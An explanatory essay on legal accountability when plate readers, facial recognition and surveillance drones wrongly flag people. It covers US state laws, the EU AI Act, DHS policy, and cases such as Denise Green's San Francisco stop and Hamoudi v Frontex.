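Washington State has one of the clearer definitions of a human check. Chapter 43.386 of its code requires "meaningful human review" when an agency uses facial recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewer must have training and the authority to alter the decision. Agencies must test the system in operational conditions before they deploy it, so a force that planned to match faces from drones could not rely on a laboratory result alone. Police generally need a warrant for live identification, except in emergencies, and cannot establish probable cause from a match alone. The definition sets no minimum time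 for the review, so a trained reviewer who spends ten seconds on a match might still satisfy it.

Under Maryland's 2024 law, a face match can't be the only basis for probable cause, and police must support it with independent evidence. If police show an eyewitness only the face the software suggested, the eyewitness's identification should not count as independent, though a court would have to decide that. Maryland also bars police from using facial recognition for live identification, so using it to scan a crowd from a drone would be illegal even if a person reviewed every flag. Under Alabama's simpler rule, from 2022, a match alone can't justify an arrest.

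Under these limits on arrests, officers in Alabama could still use a match to decide whom to approach and question, and a frightened or angry reply may then give them the further grounds they need for an arrest. The New York police's own policy closes this gap.

Under a 2025 Virginia law, an alert from a number plate reader does not by itself justify stopping a vehicle. The officer must first confirm that the plate or the vehicle's features match the record behind the alert, or find an independent reason for the stop. If officers in San Francisco had followed such a rule in 2009, they would probably not have pulled over Denise Green. If the rule applied to drones, officers on their way to a burglary would need a picture of the plate, or a look at it from behind the car, before acting on the alert.

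### Who is liable if nobody checks

The AI Act puts its duties on the maker and the agency, not on the individual reviewer. Regulators can fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules for high-risk systems, and up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent for breaking Article 5. But each country decides how far its regulators can fine public authorities, so a police force that skips the second reviewer might face no fine at all.

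The Act also doesn't give the man in the red shirt a right to damages, though he can complain to the regulator. He can claim compensation from the police under the Law Enforcement Directive if they handled his data unlawfully. He has less chance of getting compensation from the maker, because the EU's new product liability rules cover software but only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A night in a cell would qualify only if it caused a recognised psychological injury.

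In England, a wrongly arrested person can sue the chief constable, who is liable for officers' unlawful acts on duty. Data protection law also allows a claim against the force. In the United States, claims against officers and cities rest mainly on civil rights law, whether or not the state has a rule about reviewers.

The table sets out the main duties.

| Law | What somebody must check | Who checks | Before what | Who is liable for a breach |
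|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Whether live matching meets an exception | A judge or independent authority | Each use, with a request within 24 hours in an emergency | The police force, if national law allows a fine |
| AI Act, Article 14, from 2 December 2027 | The identification | Two trained people, unless the law exempts police | Any action or decision | The maker for the design; the force for how it uses the system |
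| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A decision that software would otherwise make alone | At least one person, unless a law authorises automation | A decision that significantly affects someone | The force, which may owe compensation |
| British equality duty | Whether the software is biased | The force | Use of the system, and again as evidence changes | The force, through judicial review |
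| UK data law after 2025 | A significant decision based on biometric data | A person with meaningful involvement, with narrow exceptions | The decision | The force |
| Washington State | A decision with legal or similar effects | A trained person who can alter it | No fixed moment | The agency or officers, mainly under civil rights law |
| Maryland | Whether independent evidence supports the match | Police, and a judge if they seek a warrant | Relying on the match for probable cause | The agency or officers, mainly under civil rights law |
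| Virginia, for number plates | The plate or vehicle against the record | The officer, unless there is another reason for the stop | The stop | The agency or officers, mainly under civil rights law |

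## Who has answered for wrong identifications in court

In the best-known American cases of a wrong match, the city paid, usually years later. Denise Green's case in San Francisco most resembles one involving a drone alert, because one officer received the flag and another, in a different car, acted on it. The camera was on a patrol car, and the other cases described here also started with equipment on the ground.

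### A misread plate in San Francisco

At about 11.15 p.m. on 30 March 2009, Denise Green, a 47-year-old city transit driver with no criminal record, drove her burgundy Lexus past a police car fitted with a plate reader. The software misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, the number of a wanted vehicle. *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco, et al* (Sessions, 2014), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes what happened next.

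The plate reader showed Officer Alberto Esparza a picture of the plate that was too dark and blurred to read, and he could not see the plate itself. He and his partner already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the hit for someone else to act on. He gave the number, described a dark Lexus and asked the dispatcher whether the number was wanted, but never said whether he had read the plate himself. The dispatcher said it was wanted and that it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

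Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard this on the radio. When Green drove past him, he saw that the first three characters of her plate matched. He followed her while waiting for other officers and at one point sat directly behind her at a red light. Nothing blocked his view of the plate, but he did not read the rest of it. At least four officers then pointed guns at Green, and Kim handcuffed her on her knees. He ran her full number only after officers had searched her and the car. Green said the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes. Her lawyer told the ABA Journal that she needed counselling and missed several weeks of work (*City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*).

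San Francisco trained its officers to read the plate themselves and confirm that the number was wanted before stopping a car on an alert. Esparza confirmed the number, but nobody read the whole plate. In court, the city argued that reading the plate was the job of the officer in the camera car, while Green argued that the officer making the stop should do it. No department policy assigned the job to either officer. Kim admitted that if he had read the whole plate, he would have had no grounds for the stop.

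Esparza did check with the dispatcher, but that may have made matters worse. The dispatcher correctly confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted, which probably made the hit seem more certain, although Green's plate had a different number. The mention of a grey truck should have raised doubts, because Green was driving a Lexus. But the city's lawyers treated the mismatch as a further sign of crime, since a thief might have put stolen plates on the Lexus.

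### What the court decided

The trial judge dismissed Green's case, calling Kim's belief that Esparza had checked the plate a "good faith, reasonable mistake". In May 2014 the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision, ruling that a jury could reasonably find that Kim had broken the law. It did not decide whether he had, and it refused to give Green a partial victory without a trial.

EFF took the ruling to mean that an alert without human verification is not enough for police to pull someone over. That interpretation is fair, but the city had not disputed the point, and everyone agreed that this reader sometimes made mistakes. A police force with a much more accurate reader could argue for a different result. Also, the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in only nine western states.

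San Francisco settled the lawsuit for $495,000 in October 2015, more than six years after the stop, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinances 2015* (2015). The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019) traces the city's ban on facial recognition to a review of surveillance policy that began with Green's false arrest. Five years after the ban, voters passed the measure that allows facial recognition on police drones.

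### How much suspicion a flag provides

To stop somebody briefly, American police need "reasonable suspicion", meaning specific facts that point to a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard. No fixed line separates a stop from an arrest, and officers can turn a stop into an arrest by using too much force.

Sessions thought a jury could find that Kim and his colleagues had done so. The Ninth Circuit accepts guns and handcuffs during a brief stop only in special circumstances, such as when the person resists, police have information that they are armed, or a violent crime has just happened. Green did everything the officers told her, and they had no information that she was armed. So even a correct flag for a stolen car may justify stopping the driver but not pointing a gun at her. A drone operator who tells a patrol to expect a "felony suspect", as in Flock's example, may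 be encouraging officers to use force that the flag does not justify.

Kim argued that he should not be held liable for the guns pointed at Green, because he was not pointing one himself while she was in handcuffs. Sessions replied that this was only because Kim was restraining her, and that a jury could find him an "integral participant". It is unclear how far that idea would extend to someone watching from a control room. An operator who directed the stop would probably be easier to sue than one who only reported where the car was.

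Reasonable suspicion can also end during a stop. In San Diego, two officers suspected that a car was stolen, then re-checked the plate and discovered their mistake before speaking to the people inside. The officers detained them anyway and asked for identification. According to the San Diego Reader, a judge held that the original stop was justified but that the reasonable suspicion "had dissipated" once the officers knew of the error. A patrol that learns on arrival that a drone's flag was wrong should therefore let the person go, and not look for another reason to hold them.

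### When an officer may trust a colleague

Officers may generally rely on what another officer tells them if doing so is reasonable. Sessions wrote that Kim could certainly have relied on Esparza if Esparza had looked at the plate and misread it. But Esparza had not looked at the plate or claimed to, so Kim may have relied on something nobody told him. Officers also have a duty to ask questions if the message leaves out too much.

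Suppose a drone operator radios a patrol about a flagged car. Under the reasoning in *Green*, her wording could decide who is liable:

- "I have read the plate and it matches." The patrol can probably rely on this, even if she misread it.
- "Plate alert, not checked." The patrol has to check the plate before the stop.
- "Plate alert on a dark Lexus." Kim heard roughly this, and the court left it to a jury to decide whether he should have checked.

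A police force should want the first message, but it could leave an innocent driver with nobody to sue. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, but a mistaken seizure can be reasonable. In *Hill v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a man whom police had mistaken for someone else, because they had good grounds for the mistake. If the operator honestly misreads a blurred character and the patrol reasonably trusts her, perhaps neither has violated the driver's rights.

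A careful human check makes a wrong stop less likely, but it also makes it harder for a person who is wrongly stopped to win damages. That is tolerable if damages are meant to punish carelessness, but hard to defend if they are meant to compensate someone for 20 minutes at gunpoint, which is the same experience however careful the officers were. A city could solve this by paying people it wrongly stops without requiring them to prove fault.

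### Immunity for officers, and claims against cities

Under a doctrine called qualified immunity, an official who violates someone's rights is liable for damages only if the right was "clearly established" at the time, so that a reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. The doctrine is meant to allow for reasonable mistakes.

Kim did not get immunity at that stage of Green's case because earlier decisions had established that police could not use such intrusive methods on a cooperative person without special circumstances, and because the two sides still disagreed about important facts, including what Kim knew about Esparza's check. Those decisions concerned guns and handcuffs, so they would be less useful to someone whom officers politely question for ten minutes after a face match from a drone. An officer could argue that no earlier case established how carefully to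 check such a match.

A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but the Supreme Court held in *Monell* (1978) that a city is not liable under federal civil rights law merely because it employs the officer. The injured person has to show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train officers can count as such a policy if the city knew of the danger and ignored it.

Green's claim against San Francisco went back to the trial court along with the rest of her case. The city could argue that it trained officers to check every hit, but Green could answer that it knew the plate reader made mistakes and had never decided who was responsible for catching them. A police force that sends drone alerts to patrols without assigning anyone to check them would be open to the same argument.

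Even when the law allows officers to be held personally liable, they seldom pay settlements themselves, because their employers usually cover the cost. The money then comes from taxpayers, though the officer may still face years of litigation.

### A motorcycle from Montana

In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was out with four girls from her family. Officers drew their guns, made the children lie face down in a car park and handcuffed two of them. A plate reader had flagged her car as stolen. Its plate number matched a stolen motorcycle's, but the motorcycle was from Montana.

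A rule that tells a reviewer only to "confirm the plate" would have worked for Green but not for Gilliam, because the number in Gilliam's case was right. The officers also needed to check the state and the type of vehicle, and the second check would have easily distinguished a motorcycle from a family car.

Aurora suspended one of the officers, and prosecutors did not charge anyone. The city agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million to settle the family's lawsuit.

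### A line-up built around a face match

Robert Williams's case began with a theft of watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. State police used software to compare an image from the shop's security video with their photographs, and Williams's old driving-licence picture came up as a possible match. The report on the search included a warning that the match was only an investigative lead. A detective then put the picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had not been in the shop and had only watched the video. She picked Williams. Police arrested him outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

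The software and a witness both pointed to Williams, but the witness was not independent of the software, because she was comparing the same poor video with a photograph that the software had chosen for its resemblance. Nobody seems to have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft, so the police chief's complaint about sloppy investigation is fair, though incomplete.

Williams sued the city, the chief and the detective. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. The agreement forbids arrests based on a match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from a match, without other evidence. Police must train officers in the technology's risks and review cases since 2017 in which they used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

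The terms help other people in Detroit more than the money does, because the line-up rule removes the step that made a weak match look strong. A large city can come to treat a payment as a routine expense.

### Five months in jail

Officers arrested Angela Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. Prosecutors in North Dakota had charged her with fraud and theft after a face search linked her to a bank fraud there. According to Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud and had never been to North Dakota. She spent 163 days in jail, first in Tennessee and from October in Fargo, until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. She left jail in the summer clothes she had been wearing at her arrest.

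Police admitted to "a few errors", including relying on AI tools used by a "partner agency". They apologised for any damage to the community's trust but did not apologise to Lipps. Vagle names the West Fargo police, but it remains unclear which agency ran the search and which decided the result was good enough to charge her. The department says it has since changed its AI policy.

The software's maker said its product was "one tool within a broader investigative process" and that police must corroborate the results. If a reviewer has ten seconds and two pictures, such a statement can help create a moral crumple zone. The statement is more persuasive here because detectives had time to telephone Lipps or look at her bank records.

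Vagle argues that AI tools can help police avoid accountability, partly because nobody can explain how the software reached its answer. That makes the match itself hard to challenge. But it is a poor excuse for skipping ordinary police work, because a detective did not need to understand the software to find out where Lipps had been.

A warrant makes a case like Lipps's harder to bring than Green's. The officers who make the arrest can usually rely on the warrant, and prosecutors are generally immune from damages for deciding to charge someone. That leaves the officer who applied for the warrant, but that officer is liable only if no reasonably competent officer would have thought the evidence was enough. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected the claim of a Texas man whom police had jailed for several days under a valid warrant because his brother had been using his name.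 The Court suggested that a much longer detention, despite repeated protests, might be different, and Lipps was held for more than five months.

### Who answered in each case

| | Green | Gilliam | Williams | Lipps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raised the flag | A plate reader on a police car | A plate reader | A face search by state police | A face search, apparently by a partner agency |
| Who confirmed it | The dispatcher confirmed the misread number; nobody read the plate | Officers accepted the number but missed the state and vehicle type | A security contractor, from the video | Unclear |
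| Who acted | Sergeant Kim and other officers | Aurora officers | Detroit officers | Officers in Tennessee, on charges from North Dakota |
| Who paid | San Francisco, $495,000 | Aurora, $1.9 million | Detroit, $300,000 | Unclear; donations helped her travel after her release |
| Who faced discipline | The opinion mentions nobody | One officer | The detective and a commanding officer, according to the chief | Unclear |
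| Was the maker sued? | No; Green sued the city, its police department and officers | The family's claim was against the city and its police | No | Unclear |

Cities paid in all three settlements, and in Green's case nobody had confirmed the plate. The settlements therefore don't fit the view that the person who confirms a match is accountable. They fit the institutional view better, except that the makers paid nothing as defendants.

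The main federal civil rights law applies to people who act with the authority of the state. A company that only sells software to the police usually doesn't, so it is hard to sue the company under that law. An injured person could sue under product liability law instead, but would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect, rather than the officers' failure to check the result, caused the harm.

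### What a list of incidents can show

These four cases are famous partly because they were so bad. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) covers a wider range of cases involving automated license plate readers (ALPRs). A recent version lists 279 incidents from news reports and public records, and the Institute asks the public to send in any it missed. The Institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, so it has an interest in finding abuse.

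Most of them concern officers who allegedly used the system for private purposes, such as following a former partner. An earlier version, with 197 incidents, put 31 in the category "Error". The short descriptions of those 31 suggest three main causes, though some are vague:

- In about 12, somebody or something misread the plate.
- In about ten, the hot list or other data was wrong or out of date.
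- In about nine, officers misinterpreted the information or linked the wrong car or driver to a crime.

Checking the plate against the picture would catch few errors outside the first group. Police repeatedly pulled over three drivers in Colorado because officers had put their plate numbers on a hot list by mistake. Every camera that read those plates correctly could cause another wrong stop.

Some of the longest detentions came from investigations rather than roadside alerts. Police in San Diego jailed a driver for nearly a month after mistaking the car for one at an attempted carjacking. In Atlanta, doctoral student Ladavius McNair spent 30 days in jail over a road-rage shooting. As in Lipps's case, the police had more time to check than a patrol following a moving car, but they still arrested the wrong person.

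None of the 31 error entries mentions discipline for an officer, while many of the stalking entries end with a dismissal or criminal charge. The entries are only a sentence or two long, so they may omit discipline that did occur. The Aurora entry, which appears to describe Gilliam's stop, leaves out the officer's suspension and the settlement. It also gives a misread plate as the cause, so the causes listed in the entries need checking too. If the difference is real, police forces may be punishing deliberate abuse and forgiving mistakes, which would be sensible if they also fixed the causes of those mistakes.

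The 31 errors on the Institute for Justice's list can't show how often plate readers lead to wrong stops. Calculating that rate would require the total number of stops that followed an alert and the number of wrong stops that nobody reported. The share of entries that are errors doesn't show it either, because the Institute often lists each officer in a misuse scandal separately, which lowers that share.

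One entry gives the total number of alerts but not how many drivers police stopped. Over two years, Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts for stolen cars or cars used in a felony. The cameras had misread the plate in 71 per cent of them, or about 1,013. The number of drivers wrongly stopped can depend heavily on the officers who check the alerts. If they caught 99 per cent of these errors, they would have wrongly stopped about ten drivers, but if they caught only half, they would have wrongly stopped about 500.

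### Why a drone case could be hard to find

None of the four people above was identified from a drone. The Institute's list would not include such a case, because it covers only stationary cameras and leaves out even the car-mounted kind that misread Green's plate. The Sonoma County settlement involved drones, but the complaint was about searches of private property. Claims against Frontex, the EU's border agency, have mainly concerned deportations and people turned back at the border.

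A person stopped because a drone wrongly identified her might never learn that it was the cause. An officer can truthfully tell a driver that her car "matched a description" without mentioning the aircraft or the software. If she is let go after ten minutes, there will be no trial in which her lawyer could ask for the records. To sue, she would first have to suspect that a drone was involved.

Prosecutors must disclose material evidence that could help the defence, but courts differ on what that means for a face search. In 2018 a Florida appeals court refused a man's demand for the other photographs the software had returned. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the system police had used to identify him. Most American defendants plead guilty, and many do so before a judge rules on disclosure.

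Police can also withhold drone records from the public as part of an investigation. Chula Vista, California, refused a journalist's request for a month of police drone video. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the city could not treat all of the video as exempt, though some of it might be. A court can also seal a manufacturer's technical records to protect trade secrets, and video with a short retention period may be deleted before anyone asks for it.

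Routine record-keeping can also obscure what a settlement was about. San Francisco's list of ordinances for 2015 records Green's case as "Settlement of Lawsuit - Denise Green - $495,000". The entry is one of dozens like it and doesn't mention the police or a plate reader. Anyone searching the list for cases about surveillance technology would miss it unless they already knew her name, and the same could happen with a settlement over a drone.

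Police could make such cases easier to trace by giving a short written notice to everyone they stop because of a flag. In it, the force would explain that software raised the flag, what kind of camera supplied the image, and how to ask for the records before the force deletes them. The force could delay the notice if giving it would endanger an investigation, but that reason would rarely apply once officers knew they had stopped the wrong person.

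## What changes at the border

A person a border drone flags may be in another country before anyone hears their complaint, and two governments may each have handled part of the operation. Denise Green, by contrast, could go home and look for a lawyer there after San Francisco police wrongly stopped her. Border agents also often chase people as soon as a camera detects them, without knowing who they are, so a flag can do harm even if the software identifies nobody.

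### Why it is harder to say who is accountable

A police chief can usually discipline both the reviewer who confirms a match and the officer who makes the stop. At a border, those two people may work for different governments. Texas National Guard crews fly drones to help the federal Border Patrol. Frontex, the EU's border agency, can fly surveillance aircraft over operations where national officers give the orders.

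Under EU law, border management is a "shared responsibility". Each country keeps primary responsibility for its own section of the border, according to the regulation set out in *Hamoudi v Frontex* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). Frontex is fully accountable for its own decisions and for activities that are solely its responsibility. If Frontex spots a boat, a national patrol intercepts it and someone is harmed, each can say that the other's part caused the harm.

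At the border, detection can also be enough to start a pursuit, as it was on the MQ-9 mission in Arizona. In a city, by contrast, detecting a man in a red shirt gives police no reason to approach him. Suppose a drone's software detects 100 people walking near a border, and ten of them are hikers or local residents. Agents may chase those ten, who have every right to be there, even though the software made no mistake and no false match will appear in the statistics.

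American agents need more than a sensor alert to stop a car away from the border itself. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a ground sensor alerted the Border Patrol to a vehicle on a back road in Arizona, and an agent went to look. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because of everything the agent then saw, including a driver who stiffened and avoided looking at him, although the alert had led him to that car.

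People may also be removed before they can complain. A Syrian couple and their four children landed on the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016 and soon said they wanted asylum. On 20 October, an operation coordinated by Frontex returned them to Türkiye. They first complained to Frontex in January 2017, which closed the case in October 2020, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WS and Others v Frontex* (2025). The Greek police had investigated, but refused to share their report because it was confidential. The case didn't involve a drone or face match, but a family removed because of either would encounter the same delays.

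### Does detection affect anyone's rights?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) distinguishes between systems that detect movement and those that use biometrics to identify or track people. Under its policy, the hundreds of autonomous towers along the Mexican border are not a "rights-impacting" use of AI because they only detect movement, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other civil liberties groups reply that the towers can take high-resolution images, which the government could analyse later.

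The department has a point, because a tower that detects a walker without identifying him leaves him more anonymous than a face match would. EFF's reply concerns what the government might do with the images. A more immediate objection is that agents may chase and detain someone because of a detection, which affects his liberty whether or not they know his name.

The department has treated another detection system differently. The Coast Guard had a tool for spotting people in distress in the water, which DHS classed as "high-impact", the label that replaced "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" in its 2025 inventory of AI systems. The Border Patrol also uses small drones to find people who are lost or injured in extreme heat. Software that missed them could be as deadly as software that missed a swimmer, so the risk of drowning would not be enough to justify the difference.

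The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls AI high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). If agents set out only because software flagged movement, the software's output seems to be the main basis for their action. To avoid the high-impact label, DHS would have to argue that the pursuit has no significant effect on anyone's rights or safety.

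That argument will become harder to make as CBP automates more of its surveillance. The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024) found in official records that one of the 12 components at CBP's border technology centre was autonomous, and that the agency wanted nine to be. The Markup described the aim as largely removing people from surveillance decisions between a crossing and an arrest. The article describes CBP's plan in 2024 and doesn't show how much the agency has automated since.

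DHS has a civil rights office that can advise on bias in detection and monitoring technology. But DHS's law enforcement agencies don't have to consult it, and the amount of review has varied, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### What federal rules require

OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, and train the people who operate it. Agencies must also provide suitable fail-safes, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists these duties. None requires a person to approve each flag, let alone two people. A border agency could meet them with trained operators who see an alert only after a patrol has set out.

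Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or "safely discontinue" the system. DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, didn't publish its updated inventory until July. The update generally filled in the sections on safeguards, but it doesn't show whether those safeguards were in place between April and July.

An agency can also avoid the full requirements by calling a system a pilot, provided the pilot is limited in scale and duration. DHS had said ICE's "License Plate Capture and Analysis" tool became operational in September 2025. In the July update, ICE moved the tool back to pilot status and removed the information about its safeguards, without giving a reason.

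An agency can also decide that a system it presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact after all. CBP did this for a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no justification, and deleted the description of safeguards it had already written. Tom Bowman, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, complains that when DHS decides a system is less risky than it had thought, "the file gets thinner". He also credits the department for revisiting the inventory at all.

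These exemptions matter for drones and towers because classification determines how much an agency has to check and disclose. If DHS decides that detection is not high-impact, OMB doesn't require DHS to offer an appeal process to people agents chased because of an alert.

### A phone app that identifies people

Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE and CBP agents have used since May 2025, shows what can happen when border technology identifies people, although it is not a drone system. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the image to CBP's matching systems. It then displays what DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* calls "possible matches", with information about each person.

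Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials told him that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to his account, quoted in *Mobile Fortify*, an officer may ignore evidence that the person is an American citizen. If he is right, ICE gives a match more weight than do the police forces that call it only a lead.

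EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, and its allies wrote to DHS that they knew of no US law enforcement agency other than ICE that treats a face match as conclusive. By contrast, they say, CBP, which developed the app, checks federally issued identity documents if there is a problem with a match. The ACLU of Maine is more critical of CBP, and accuses both ICE and the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, of treating matches carelessly.

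Most of this account comes from critics, and ICE may well give its agents more careful instructions than Thompson describes. But DHS has done little to correct him. When reporters asked about the app in October 2025, the department said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

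A person the app misidentifies can show the agent a passport, but this helps little if the agent may disregard it. EPIC's letter cites a report that ICE wrongly decided a US citizen "could be deported based on biometric confirmation of his identity".

The inventory lists the app as deployed and high-impact. In a copy from February 2026, nine months after agents began using the app, ICE still listed its testing, impact assessment, operator training and appeal process as "in-progress". The July update may have changed those entries. Even so, agents were photographing people before ICE had finished setting up a way for those people to appeal.

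The entry also shows how agencies can divide responsibility for one match. An ICE agent takes the photograph, CBP owns and operates the matching models, and CBP's supplier is the Japanese company NEC. ICE chose to use the models, even if it "did not train, test, or evaluate" them, as DHS said when lawmakers asked how the app had been tested, according to MeriTalk.

According to EPIC, people cannot opt out of a scan, and the government keeps their data for 15 years even if they are citizens. British Transport Police, by contrast, normally delete biometric data from alerts within 24 hours.

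### What the EU's AI Act requires at the border

The EU's AI Act classes detecting people at the border as a high-risk use, which is almost the opposite of DHS's view. Annex III of the Act covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people in migration, asylum or border control, except those that only verify travel documents. The same part of the annex covers lie detectors, software that assesses the risk a traveller poses, and software that helps officials examine asylum and visa applications.

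Drone software that detects people crossing a border therefore appears to be high-risk even if it cannot recognise anyone. If so, the Act's human oversight duties will apply to it from 2 December 2027. A maker might still claim an exemption by arguing that its software only does preparatory work and does not materially influence decisions. That argument would be weak if a patrol set off whenever the software flagged someone.

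| | Police in a city | Border and migration authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Live face matching | Banned in public places unless an exception applies and a judge or independent authority agrees | The ban covers only law enforcement in public places, and the Act's recitals exclude border control areas |
| Detecting people without identifying them | Usually not high-risk | High-risk, unless an exemption applies |
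| Two people to confirm a face match | Required unless the law treats it as disproportionate | The same |
| Entry in the EU's register of systems | In a part closed to the public | The same |

Whether the ban on live face matching applies may depend on how a country treats illegal entry. If illegal entry is a crime, using a drone to match faces on a public beach and find people who entered illegally is arguably law enforcement. The ban would then apply, and illegal entry is not among the serious crimes that allow an exception. If illegal entry is an administrative matter, the ban might not cover the same flight.

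In the European Commission's text of Article 14, the opt-out from the two-person rule covers migration and asylum as well as border control. Urgency may justify the opt-out when someone is about to disappear into a forest, but not when the person is already in a reception centre. A government could write a narrower exemption than the Act allows, letting one person act alone only during a pursuit.

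The AI components of the EU's large databases have more time to comply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, those in use before August 2027 have until the end of 2030. The databases include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. If a border force bought a new drone system in 2028 and searched one of these databases with its images, the drone software would have to comply at once, while the matching software might have another two years.

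The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a drone that watches for both smugglers and invading soldiers would still be covered. But outsiders may find it hard to check what a military drone near a border is used for. Frontex's systems are covered, and the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU agencies up to 750,000 euros for breaking the high-risk rules, far less than the maximum for a company.

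### One sighting over the Aegean

Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos with 21 other people on the morning of 28 April 2020. By his account, the group asked residents to call the police, who took their phones and drove them back to the beach. The Greek authorities then put them to sea, where they ended up on a life raft with no engine. The Turkish coast guard picked them up the next afternoon. Removing people like this without letting them ask for asylum is called a pushback.

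Hamoudi says that a Frontex surveillance plane flew over twice while he was at sea. He says the plane had a camera, but does not claim that software identified anyone. Frontex was taking part in two operations in the area at the time, so there should have been someone to report a sighting to. Each operation has a coordinating officer, who must monitor respect for fundamental rights and report to Frontex's executive director. If the director finds violations that are serious or likely to persist, he or she must suspend or end the activity, in whole or in part.

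Frontex and Hamoudi disagree about what happened to any sighting of the raft. Frontex says nobody notified it of an incident or gave it information about one. Hamoudi argues that the crew of a well-equipped plane could hardly have missed the raft, and that Frontex had a culture of "turning a blind eye". He also says journalists found three operations from those two days in a Frontex database under "prevention of departure", a label that suggests the boats never left Türkiye. If one of those entries describes his raft, anyone who relied on the database would have had no reason to suspect a pushback.

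Hamoudi also cites a report by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. He says it found that Frontex moved aircraft away to avoid witnessing incidents, and that its officers kept quiet because they feared retaliation from the host country. The Court of Justice noted that the report mentions collective expulsions on those two days, and that two Frontex units had judged press accounts of them credible. That makes it harder for Frontex to say it knew nothing, though the units could have made that judgment weeks after the events.

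In the central Mediterranean, critics usually object that Frontex shares its sightings. When one of its planes or drones finds a boat in distress, Frontex alerts national rescue centres, including Libya's. It says that the law of the sea requires this and that the alerts save lives. Human Rights Watch and others say that Libyan patrols use the information to take people back to detention and abuse. Both accounts can be true, because a correct sighting can save people from drowning and also lead to their return to the people they were fleeing.

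### What the courts said about Frontex

In December 2023 the General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed Hamoudi's claim for 500,000 euros without a hearing. It said he had not proved that he was there. He couldn't remember the exact date of his journey or identify the others in the group, and he wasn't clearly recognisable in the photographs he submitted. The court also refused his requests to make Frontex produce its records, which might have included better pictures.

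On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice set that decision aside. People in Hamoudi's position need only present prima facie evidence, which is enough to support their account unless it is rebutted. A detailed, specific and consistent statement can be enough, and a press investigation supported Hamoudi's. The Court noted that the authorities may have taken people's phones and that Frontex is likely to hold relevant information. Demanding conclusive proof could give the agency immunity in practice. The General Court must now investigate and obtain the information Frontex has.

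The Syrian family from Milos, who had asked for about 136,000 euros, lost their first case in September 2023 for a different reason. The General Court held that Frontex had not caused their losses, because it gave only technical and operational support and Greece alone could decide whom to return. The court also held that the costs of the family's later flight to Iraq resulted from their own choices.

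The Court of Justice largely overturned this ruling on the same day it ruled in Hamoudi's case. It held that Frontex cannot judge whether a country was right to order someone's return, but must check that a written order exists for everyone on the flight. Frontex argued that EU law gave it no such power and that it had to cooperate in good faith with Greece. But Greece had sent it only a list of people who hadn't applied for asylum. The Court also said the family's decision to flee Türkiye might not break the link to Frontex's conduct if fleeing was a reasonable response to their situation.

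Neither judgment found Frontex liable, and both cases went back to the General Court. Völkerrechtsblog's *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* (2026) noted in March that no court had held the agency liable for involvement in pushbacks. A related claim, *FM v Frontex*, was still awaiting judgment in February, according to Verfassungsblog's *Frontex Under Scrutiny* (2026). Greece agreed to pay the Syrian family 75,000 euros, plus costs, to settle a separate case.

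### When one agency spots people and another acts

The family's case weakens the defence that only the country in command can be liable. The Court of Justice held that Greece's liability for the officers on the flight did not automatically exclude Frontex's, so both can be liable for the same harm.

To win a claim against Frontex, someone whom a Greek patrol pushed back after a Frontex sighting would have to prove unlawful conduct, actual damage and a causal link between them (EU Law Analysis, 2026). Telling a patrol where a boat is would not usually be unlawful. The claim would be stronger if Frontex kept sending sightings to a patrol that it knew had pushed people back before. Frontex could still argue that the patrol would have found the boat anyway.

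Hamoudi's allegation is different because he says the plane appeared after the pushback had begun. He complains that Frontex saw what was happening, or should have, and did nothing, so he doesn't need to show that the sighting led the Greek authorities to him. To win damages, he may have to show that a report from the crew would have changed what happened to him, which is difficult if the raft was already close to Turkish waters.

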